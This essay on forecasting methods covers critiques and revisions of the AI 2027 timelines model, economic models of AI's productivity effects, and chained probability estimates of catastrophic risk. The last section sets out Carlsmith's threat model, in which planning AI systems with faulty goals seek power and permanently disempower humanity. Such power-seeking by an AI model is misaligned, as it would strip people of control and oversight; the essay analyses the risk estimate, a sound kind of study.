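The growth factor first attracted attention in the forecast that accompanied AI 2027 in April 2025. The forecast's milestone was a superhuman coder, which can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the forecast's two methods started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, with a first doubling in 4.5 months, and extended it to the horizon such a coder would need. Lifland set that horizon at 10 years, and a second forecaster set it at 1.5 months. The forecasters gave 40% to 45% of the weight to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last.

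In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal objected that this curve becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting horizon or the threshold. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date was still 2035.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the systems already are. Halving the starting horizon then adds a doubling of 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 months at the beginning and leaves the rest of the curve unchanged. This is coherent, but it means that the starting horizon and the first doubling time are not independent, so a sensitivity analysis that varies only the horizon will understate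 its effect.

The main disagreement was about why growth should be superexponential. titotal found that one of the original arguments was backwards. The forecasters had noted that companies now release models sooner after training, but that would mean progress inside the companies has been slower than release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. The group now relies on two others. First, an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth can't reach with finite effective compute. Second, long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at some long tasks should improve at many others.

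titotal doubts both. Even very capable systems may succeed less often as tasks get longer, which would keep the horizon finite, and AI has far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from than of short tasks. To support an infinite horizon, the group also counts a success only if the AI works as quickly as a typical person at the company and uses a proportionate amount of compute. METR sets no such conditions, so the group is extrapolating a slightly different quantity from the one METR measured, though it believes that the existing data roughly meet the conditions.

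The argument from infinite horizons shows at most that growth must eventually become faster than exponential. The horizon could grow exponentially until it reached ten years and only then accelerate, and an r of 1 would then be right for almost the whole forecast. The group accepts that something like this is conceivable but expects the acceleration to begin earlier. Lifland tried to check d by estimating how much harder some doublings are than others, without looking at what his answers implied. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks gave about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. He kept a single constant, with a median of 0.92, because he found no better curve that was as simple. His own estimates therefore imply that the equation has the wrong form, as well as an uncertain parameter. The original forecast fixed the reduction at 10% with no uncertainty, and Lifland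 added a range in the next version.

titotal also ran the model backwards and found that AI tools would have reduced the speed of research in 2022 to about 0.6 of its normal rate, which contradicted the forecasters' own estimates. The cause was a mistake in the code. The model took the speed of research from 1.1 times normal today to 8.5 times normal with a superhuman coder, and put the halfway point at the geometric mean, √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Lifland had meant to do this only with the extra speed, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. That gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87 at the halfway point. Correcting this one line of reasoning delayed the median date by 9 months.

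The two sides disagree about how much weight to give tests against past data. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal's demand for agreement with past data goes too far in several places. The measurements are few and noisy, so a good fit to them is weak evidence for a curve. But running the model backwards exposed an error that its developers could have caught by doing the same before publication.

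Two other objections were about how the forecast was presented. The best-known graph of the AI 2027 forecast didn't come from the model. Its designers meant it to show a curve where each doubling became 15% easier, but a second coding mistake changed the curve. The group apologised, but pointed out that the curve was above the model's central path in 2025, so the new results it had cited as support would have looked even better compared with that path.

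In the second method, the forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on METR's RE-Bench tasks to estimate when AI would reach 1.5, their figure for the best human. titotal showed that they had guessed the curve's ceiling of 2.0, and that with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. The simulation didn't use the fitted date, because each forecaster entered a date by hand. The forecasters replied that the fit had informed those judgements, and they made this clearer in their write-up. Their reply answers the charge of misrepresentation but does less to address the objection that the data contributed little.

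titotal concluded that a model with at least nine parameters is too complicated for 11 data points, and that people shouldn't base life decisions on it. The group answered that a forecaster who leaves out an important factor has to adjust for it by intuition, which is harder for others to check, and that decisions such as whether to go to law school depend on some view of AI's future in any case. The exchange supports the point about checking, since titotal could find the mistakes only because the group had published its code. It doesn't show that the extra parameters made the forecast more accurate.

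The corrections from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, together with a few smaller changes by the group, moved the median date from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, so it remained a serious possibility but was no longer more likely than not.

### What the later revisions changed

The AI Futures Model replaced the AI 2027 model in December 2025. With every parameter at its median, the change moved the forecast for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference as follows.

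| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Revised parameters, mostly for the growth of the time horizon | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

The group attributes only 0.6 years, within the first row, directly to new measurements, because the 80% horizon had grown more slowly than expected. Three of the five years came from changes to the form of the model. The old version implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, with no allowance for improvements becoming harder to find. It also contained the mistake that titotal had found. The difference also depends on which version of the old model is used for comparison. The version with exponential growth gave September 2028, which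 makes the difference only 3.25 years.

Lifland got a median of late 2030 for an automated coder from the new model, then moved it to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

In April 2026, the forecasts moved in the other direction. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brings Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The update gives four reasons: the results of new AI models, METR's new task suite, a shorter doubling time, and a cut in the required horizon from three years to one.

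Only the new models' results were clearly new evidence about AI. Some of the shorter doubling time came from the change of suite, and the required horizon was cut because of a changed judgement about what an automated coder needs. In the example that starts at 12 hours, that cut would bring the date forward by about 3 months if r is 0.9, 6 months if r is 1 and 13 months if r is 1.1. For someone who expects superexponential growth, as Kokotajlo does, the cut probably explains only a small part of a shift of well over a year.

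In their August 2026 revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their model far more than their dates, which became only slightly earlier. They name two "huge weaknesses" of relying on the time horizon. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagree strongly about superexponential growth, which can lead to very different dates. They added two alternatives, company revenue and coding uplift, and prefer uplift. To forecast from uplift, they take the amount by which it exceeds 1, estimate how quickly that amount doubles, and extend the trend to the uplift expected of an automated coder.

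A forecast that extrapolates uplift depends less on r than one that extrapolates the time horizon, because it needs fewer doublings. Suppose AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today, and an automated coder corresponds to 10 times. The excess over 1 has to grow from 0.5 to 9, which takes only 4.2 doublings. If the first doubling takes 6 months, values of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 for r give about 21, 25 and 29 months, compared with a range of 31 to 117 months for the time horizon. The drawback is the quality of the data on uplift. In December Kokotajlo wrote that he would rather extrapolate uplift than the time horizon, but that the regular, high-quality studies this would require did not exist.

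The largest move towards earlier dates came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Until then Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect one in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This milestone comes later than the automated coder because the AI must replace researchers as well as programmers, so its date isn't directly comparable with those in the earlier revisions.

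This revision responded to new evidence, but applying that evidence to the forecast requires another uncertain step. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. For METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, the same calculation attributes a factor of 1.2 to 2.4 to AI. In a model where faster research leads to better AI and still faster research, the two ends of that range imply very different dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi also argues that small changes in acceleration make a large difference, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

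## How the choice of economic model changes forecasts of AI's effects

Forecasts of economic growth would differ widely even if everyone agreed on the year in which AI could replace a human researcher. Published estimates range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra productivity growth a year to an economy that grows by 18% a year. Some of that range comes from different expectations about AI, so to measure how much comes from the choice of economic model, an analyst has to hold AI's capability fixed and change only the model that converts it into output.

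### One formula, two answers

The simplest such model divides the economy into tasks, such as drafting a contract or answering a customer, and multiplies three numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × share adopted × cost saving

If AI could help with 20% of tasks by value, firms used it for half of those tasks, and it cut the cost of each by 30%, production would cost 3% less. The formula is based on Hulten's theorem, which states that a small saving on one task raises total productivity in proportion to that task's share of the economy. Like the slope rule for errors, it is a first-order approximation, so it is most accurate for small changes.

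Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, applied the formula to the next ten years. He added labour's share of costs as a fourth term because he counts only savings on labour. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same equation with different inputs. Both papers estimate the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of labour and capital combined.

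| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those for which AI is worth its cost | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 9.7 |

On a logarithmic scale, exposure accounts for nearly half of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's, the share worth automating for about a third, and the cost saving for the rest. But putting only Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure into Acemoglu's calculation raises his estimate to just 0.21 points a year. The increases from changing each of the three inputs separately sum to 0.26 points, while changing all three together adds 0.61, so more than half of the gap comes from the interaction between the inputs.

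The two exposure figures measure different things. The lower one comes from a study of which tasks language models could speed up, and the higher one from a study of the abilities that jobs require. The higher figure is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is similar to the share of GDP.

They have a better case on the second input. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision at current prices, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will not get cheaper. The 50% figure is based on computing costs falling by 22% a year. Both figures describe computer vision, which may be a poor guide to language models.

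To estimate the cost saving, Acemoglu averaged a 40% gain in a writing experiment and a 14% gain among customer service staff. He left out a third experiment, in which programmers gained 56%, because its task was too narrow. Aghion and Bunel included it, and their average of 40% seems to use the 25% gain that the customer service staff reached after a few months instead of 14%.

Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI will add 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth if every input is at the bottom of its plausible range, and 1.24 points if every input is at the top. They also tried a different method, which assumes that AI will raise growth as much as an earlier technology did. Electricity raised European productivity growth from 1.8% to 3.1% a year in the 1920s, and computers raised American growth from 1.4% to 2.2% around 2000, so this method gives 1.3 or 0.8 points. These figures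 only modestly support their other estimate, because choosing two successful technologies for comparison largely determines the result.

Later work in the same framework gives results nearer to theirs than to Acemoglu's. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, add up projections for 65 American industries and get up to 0.9 points of TFP a year. The speed of adoption alone can make a large difference. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* reports gains in labour productivity (output per hour or per worker) of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for the United States and Britain, depending on how quickly firms adopt AI.

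### When the remaining tasks limit output

Hulten's theorem becomes unreliable when AI makes some tasks many times faster. The result then depends on how easily those tasks can replace the ones that AI leaves unchanged. The equation that related extra code to extra software releases also applies here:

output multiple = (s × A^ρ + 1 − s)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

AI makes a share s of the work A times as fast, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. When σ is 1, the output multiple is A^s. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, so the slow ones limit total output. When σ is above 1, people can concentrate on the tasks AI does best. The table gives the output multiple when AI speeds up half of the work.

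| Speed-up | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.44 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 166 |

The three models give such similar answers for a twofold speed-up that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference, but for a thousandfold speed-up the highest answer is 83 times the lowest. Evidence from today's AI tools is therefore little help in determining which value of σ is right, although the forecast for much more capable systems depends heavily on it.

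When σ is 0.5, speeding up half the work without limit can at most double output. The limit is 10 times if AI covers 90% of the work and 100 times if it covers 99%. If AI covers everything, this limit disappears, and a thousandfold speed-up raises output a thousandfold whatever the value of σ. The last few per cent of tasks therefore raise the limit far more than the first few. A forecast that AI will be able to do "most" work is too vague to determine the limit, because "most" could mean 90% or 99%.

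The same effect occurs between industries. As AI makes some services cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on things it hasn't improved, such as haircuts or nursing care, and this shift holds down average growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

### Anthropic's estimates

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses records of AI use instead of the published experiments. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task took with AI and would have taken a professional without it. The average estimated saving was about 80%. The researchers matched the conversations to a standard list of occupational tasks, weighted each task by its share of American wages, and assumed no gain for tasks that did not appear in the conversations. They calculated that if the whole economy adopted the AI of late 2025 over ten years,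 labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year. This is equivalent to about 1.1 points of TFP growth a year, some 15 times Acemoglu's figure.

Most of this gap comes from the size of the savings. Anthropic measures each saving as a logarithm, so a task that takes a fifth of the time counts as ln 5, or 1.61, compared with Acemoglu's 0.27. If every task had that saving, the covered tasks would have to make up about 11% of wages to produce the 1.8-point estimate. Acemoglu's first two inputs give 4.6%, so the difference in coverage accounts for a factor of about 2.4 and the difference in savings for a factor of about 6.

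The savings are also the weakest part of the estimate. The conversations don't show the time people later spend checking or correcting Claude's work. Randomised trials have usually found smaller savings, from 14% to 56%, and one found a loss of time. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, Claude's estimates ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers' own estimates did (correlations of 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers). This is a useful check on the estimates of time taken without AI, but not on those of time taken with it.

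Anthropic revisited the calculation in its *Economic Index report* of January 2026, using a million conversations and a million records from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. The researchers tested two objections. They multiplied each task's saving by its success rate because AI often fails, and they varied σ because some tasks within a job are hard to replace.

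| Extra labour productivity growth, points a year | Conversations | API |
|---|---|---|
| Original method (σ = 1) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Allowing for bottleneck tasks (σ = 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Allowing for both | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Tasks easy to substitute (σ = 1.5) | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Failed tasks alone lower the estimate for conversations by 0.6 points, but they lower it by only 0.1 when σ is 0.5, because slower work on other tasks makes little difference to a job that bottlenecks already limit. σ changes the API figures more because companies use the API for a narrower set of tasks. Anthropic applied σ only within occupations, so its figures omit bottlenecks between occupations, such as a shortage of electricians to build data centres.

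The less prominent choice of which tasks to count affects the estimate more than either adjustment. Many tasks in the larger sample are rare, and the researchers counted only those with at least 200 observations. Counting every task with at least 15 would give an estimate of about 5 points a year. They chose the higher cut-off because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8, so the agreement between the two reports does not confirm that figure. Including the rare tasks requires the strong assumption that as few as 15 conversations show how much AI can save on a task throughout the economy. But excluding them assumes that AI saves nothing on them, which is probably an underestimate.

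### When AI speeds up research

All these estimates describe a one-time rise in productivity over about ten years. The extra growth stops once every firm has adopted AI. But AI could also help to produce new ideas, in which case the distinction between raising the level of productivity and raising its growth rate matters as much as it does for damage functions.

A simple model treats technology as a whole much as Kwa's model treats AI software:

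growth of technology per year = R / T^β

Here T is the level of technology, R is the amount of research, and β again measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI doubles R once. If β is 0, technology grows twice as fast forever. If β is 1, growth speeds up for a time and then returns to its old rate, and technology eventually reaches twice the level it would have reached otherwise.

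Growth can keep accelerating only if better technology leads to more research, for example because a richer economy runs more AI researchers. If the amount of research R is proportional to T^γ, where T is the level of technology, then the growth rate is proportional to T^(γ − β), where β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology improves. As T increases, the growth rate rises without limit if γ is larger than β and falls if γ is smaller. A small disagreement about either exponent can therefore change the forecast from explosive growth to a slowdown.

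*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out its most important channels. It suggests that even a moderate change, such as more fields of science relying on computing power, could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel also leave research out of their calculation, but they say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound. They add that AI's effect on research is hard to quantify because AI can propose millions of new materials, but laboratories still have to test them.

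Research has bottlenecks of its own, and economists disagree about whether they prevent explosive growth. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Jones and Tonetti find that slow-improving human labour holds growth back even when AI can automate both production and research. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough. Both can be right, because the limits calculated above stop the acceleration if the set of human tasks is fixed, but not if it shrinks quickly enough. With σ at 0.5, output can't exceed 10 times its old level while people do 10% of the work, but the limit rises to 100 times if that share falls to 1%.

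### The formula and GATE

GATE, the Epoch AI model given as the first example of an AI chain, uses a different form for almost every part of the calculation.

| | Task-based formula | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can do | a fixed figure from studies of jobs | rises with effective compute |
| Investment in AI | outside the model | a planner chooses it |
| Feedback | none | higher output pays for more computing power |
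| Tasks left to people | reduce the total in proportion to their share | can limit output |
| Research | left out | AI hardware and software only |
| Result | one gain over ten years | a path for output, which can accelerate |

The largest difference comes from the feedback loop in GATE, where part of the gain in output is invested in further automation. Acemoglu's formula has no such loop, so its calculation ends with a 0.7% gain in output.

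Each set of inputs to GATE gives a different path, so it has no single central result to compare with 0.07 or 0.68 points a year. If the threshold for full automation is high enough, the economic gain stays small. Different inputs therefore explain part of the gap between GATE and Acemoglu, as they did for the gap between Acemoglu and Aghion and Bunel. GATE also differs in form, because it can represent an acceleration that the formula can't.

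Some of GATE's simplifications raise its growth forecasts. The planner foresees the future perfectly unless the user switches on uncertainty, which Epoch AI expects would slow investment. The model also ignores shortages of training data and doesn't distinguish mental from physical tasks, although robots may take much longer to automate a building site than software takes to automate an office. Other simplifications lower the forecasts, because GATE leaves out all technological progress unrelated to AI and any benefit of AI to research in fields such as medicine. It does include the cost of expanding production quickly, and users can add a fixed resource, such as land, that limits output even after full automation.

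*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes what would happen if human thought were no longer essential to production. Growth would accelerate, but physical capital would become the new bottleneck, because removing one constraint from this kind of model makes another one bind.

### One scenario, many economists

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) held AI capability fixed by asking people to forecast the economy under the same scenarios. Each respondent in effect supplied their own economic model. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute helped to run, covered 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public.

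In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person. Respondents had to consider that regulation and habit might delay the use of AI.

The median economist forecast annual GDP growth of 3.5% by 2050 in this scenario, compared with 5.3% for the AI experts, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. An economy doubles in about 20 years at the first rate and 13 years at the second. Economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55%, with AI causing about half of the drop. They expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of wealth.

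Growth models can give much higher numbers. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several forecasts, including a scenario by Korinek and Suh in which full automation takes 20 years and growth rises from 2% to 18% a year. At that rate the economy doubles about every four years. This scenario isn't directly comparable with the survey, because full automation covers more than "most" tasks, and if bottlenecks are strong, the remaining tasks could account for much of the gap.

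Karger and colleagues also decomposed the variance of the experts' long-run forecasts and found that the experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about how soon it will arrive. If that is right, better forecasts of AI capability would leave most of the disagreement unresolved. The study's design may exaggerate this result, because the scenarios fix AI's abilities only in 2030 but the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two economists who expect different AI progress between 2030 and 2050 would appear to disagree about AI's economic effects.

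The survey also cannot show why the forecasts differ. An economist who forecasts 3.5% growth may expect strong bottlenecks or slow adoption, or may only be noting that American growth has seldom stayed above that rate for long.

### Size, sign, ranking and decision

The forecast size of AI's economic effect clearly depends on the choice of model. The direction of the change in output is much more certain, since all of these models give a gain, but wages could rise or fall. While people still do some essential tasks, cheaper AI can make those tasks more valuable and raise pay. If AI can do every task, pay may collapse. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reports that in Korinek and Suh's work, wages rise, stagnate or collapse depending on the scenario.

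Changing σ can also reverse the ranking of policy options. Suppose AI does half of the work ten times as fast, and a government can pay either to make that half a hundred times as fast or to extend the tenfold speed-up to 60% of the work. When σ is 1, the first option raises output to 10 times its original level and the second raises it to about 4 times. When σ is 0.5, the first raises it to 1.98 times and the second to 2.17 times. Extending AI to more of the work is therefore the better option only if the tasks AI does badly are a strong enough bottleneck.

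Decisions about public finance also depend on the choice of model. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) put Acemoglu's estimate at 0.1 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year and Aghion and Bunel's at about 1 point. If a finance ministry's pension plan needs an extra 0.5 points a year, the ministry could rely on AI under Aghion and Bunel's estimate or Anthropic's lowest figure of 0.6, but not under Acemoglu's estimate.

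The case for job retraining depends less on which growth forecast is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that 72% of the economists surveyed supported it. They expect it to raise labour force participation by 1 percentage point in the rapid scenario, which would offset only a small part of a seven-point fall.

Another conclusion that holds across most models is that very fast growth requires AI either to take over nearly all essential work or to speed up research enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Improving AI in the areas where it already does well is not enough if other tasks remain slow and hard to replace.

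### Which observations could separate the models

Acemoglu expects AI to be worth using for 23% of exposed tasks, while Aghion and Bunel expect 50%. Adoption surveys could settle part of this dispute, but they would need to count tasks rather than firms, because a firm that uses AI for one task and a firm that uses it for a hundred both count as adopters.

Productivity data will distinguish the larger estimates from the smaller ones, but slowly. American labour productivity has grown by 1.8% a year since 2019. Suppose growth in any one year typically differs from that trend by 1.5 points. Average growth over n years then typically differs from it by 1.5 / √n points, and an increase has to be about twice that to stand out. An extra 1.8 points a year would be visible after about 3 years and an extra 1 point after 9, while Acemoglu's estimate of 0.1 points would take 900 years. Even a large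 effect may start late. Factories took about 30 years to gain much from electricity, because they first had to replace the central shaft that drove all their machines. A few years of ordinary growth would therefore be weak evidence against Aghion and Bunel's estimate.

Records of how workers within an occupation divide their time could reveal the value of σ before national statistics do. A home inspector who writes reports faster with AI still has to visit each house. If tasks are complements, inspectors will spend a growing share of their hours on visits, whereas if tasks are easy to substitute, workers will shift their hours towards the tasks that AI speeds up. However, these records would reflect only the speed-ups that AI has achieved so far.

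A long decline in wages relative to income from physical capital would be evidence that human work is ceasing to be essential. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* predicts this decline for the case in which production no longer needs human thought. A rise in the share of income that goes to AI companies would be weaker evidence, and not enough on its own, because in the paper that share also rises temporarily if AI remains a tool, then falls back as human work becomes the bottleneck.

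## Chains of probabilities in estimates of catastrophic risk

Some forecasts ask whether an event will happen, not how large an effect will be. To estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never occurred, forecasters often list the steps that would lead to it. They estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three steps A, B and C,

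P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the bar means "given". This formula is exact for any three events, so when the answer is wrong, the fault lies in the probabilities or in the choice of steps.

Modest changes at every step can change the conclusion, as the table shows for a chain of six steps.

| Probability of each step | Probability of all six |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
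| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |

A forecaster who raises the probability of every step from 70% to 90% goes from thinking the catastrophe unlikely to thinking it more likely than not. Yet few people could explain why a step's probability should be 90% rather than 80%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known chain of this kind in AI safety. It concerns AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Power helps with almost any goal, so such a system might try to take it from people if its goals were faulty. The table gives Carlsmith's probability for each premise by 2070, assuming that the earlier premises are true.

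| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
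| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate was therefore about 5%. He gave premise 3 a probability of only 40%, partly because training and testing might remove many dangerous tendencies before anyone uses a system. He also gave premise 5 a probability of 40%, because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less severe than the loss of all human power.

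In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Raising each of the first five probabilities by no more than 12 percentage points would be enough. If they rose to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the product would be just over 10%.

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He also worried that he discusses these questions mostly with people who are already concerned about them. The estimate is therefore better evidence that he considers the risk substantial than that the risk is 5% rather than 10%.

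### When the steps depend on each other

A forecaster who estimates the probability of each step in isolation and then multiplies the results treats the steps as independent. If the steps have a common cause, the product is too low.

Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and each has a probability of 90% if AI turns out to be hard to control but only 10% if it turns out to be easy. The forecaster thinks the two cases equally likely. In isolation, each step has a probability of 50%, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the correct answer is

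0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

To get 36.5% from the chain, the forecaster has to update the probabilities of the later steps after each step. The first step has a probability of 50%. If it happens, the probability that AI is hard to control rises from 50% to 90%. The second step then has a probability of 82%, and if that happens too, the third has a probability of 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives 36.5%.

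Dependence can also work in the opposite direction. If a $1 trillion disaster led governments to restrict AI, the next step would become less likely, and a forecaster who ignored this would overestimate the overall probability. Carlsmith weighs both effects in premise 5. A disaster on that scale would mean earlier safeguards had failed, but it could also provoke a much stronger response.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

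Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and especially pessimistic writer on AI risk, argues that long chains of probabilities tend to make events look less likely than they are, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes the argument and responds to it, because Yudkowsky had used one of jefftk's posts as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example". That post estimated the chance that cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death, would one day allow them to be revived.

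Yudkowsky's main objection is that people fail to condition on the earlier steps. He thinks even those who try change their beliefs less than they would if they saw those steps happen. He suspects that the forecaster Nate Silver made this mistake when he divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Silver was probably picturing the weak candidate he expected, not one who had already won the earlier stages. jefftk replies that his own probabilities were conditional, but accepts that surprising events are hard to imagine fully and that this is a reason to trust such estimates less.

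Yudkowsky also objects that forecasters leave out alternative routes and so treat optional steps as necessary. In the cryonics case, jefftk considered other routes and found them too unlikely to matter. The objection is stronger against Carlsmith's chain, and he accepts it. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, and a system that lacks one of the three listed properties might still seek power. If his probabilities are right, their product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and he would add a percentage point or two for the missing routes.

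The remaining objection is that a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps, because people avoid extreme probabilities. Suppose someone gives an event a probability of 50%. If a sceptic splits it into three steps and the same person gives each 60%, the probability falls to 22%, although nobody has learned anything new. jefftk agrees that forecasters have to guard against this. The first version of his cryonics estimate had so many categories for "other" problems that together they had a 75% chance of preventing revival.

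The same habit can also exaggerate a risk. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has argued that catastrophe could be the default, which people avoid only if several things go right. If six things have to go right and each has a probability of 80%, the chance of safety is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. The estimate can therefore depend more on whether the steps lead to disaster or to safety than on the probability given to any one step.

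### Does splitting an estimate lower it?

Carlsmith tested his estimate by reducing the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is 4.6%, so using fewer steps did not raise his estimate. If anything, it should have risen slightly, because the shorter version also covers catastrophes that happen without strong incentives. The result is weak evidence against the objection, because he was trying to keep the two versions consistent and had become used to thinking in six steps.

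A survey provides a somewhat better test. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step in a chain like Carlsmith's, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). Respondents also directly estimated the probability that an out-of-control AGI would cause a catastrophe.

| | All 42 respondents | 14 self-described experts |
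|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate, average | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Product of the average for each step | 18.7% | 29.6% |

The products are 19% and 24% lower than the direct estimates. Yudkowsky predicts a gap in this direction, but this one is much too small to drive a probability towards zero. The gap may understate the problem, because people who answer both kinds of question on one form can adjust their answers to match.

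Splitting the estimate also showed where people disagreed. The experts put the chance that a misbehaving AGI would disempower nearly everyone at 76%, and respondents as a whole put it at 57%. On a logarithmic scale, that step accounts for about 60% of the difference between the two products.

jefftk defends splitting as a general method because it makes people think through what has to happen. His example is the conversion funnel, which companies use to forecast sales. If 40% of visitors to a website look at a product, 10% of those put it in their basket and 50% of those pay, then 2% of visitors buy. He says such estimates do much better than guessing the total, though he gives no data. The claim is plausible for funnels, because a company can measure each rate from thousands of earlier visitors, and those rates are already conditional on the step before. Nobody can measure most of Carlsmith's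 steps in this way. Splitting helps most when the steps really are necessary and when forecasters know more about the individual steps than about the whole.

### Average risk and typical risk

To study parameter uncertainty, Bates drew a probability for each step at random from the survey answers, multiplied the draws, and repeated this many times. The result is a distribution of possible risks, more than half of which lies below 3%. Bates gives 1.6% as the best estimate of the risk.

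The low figures arise because the probabilities are multiplied, so one unlikely step is enough to make the overall risk low. Suppose a chain has two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other. The risk is then 81% in a quarter of cases, 9% in half of them and 1% in the remaining quarter. The mean risk is 25%, but the median is 9%.

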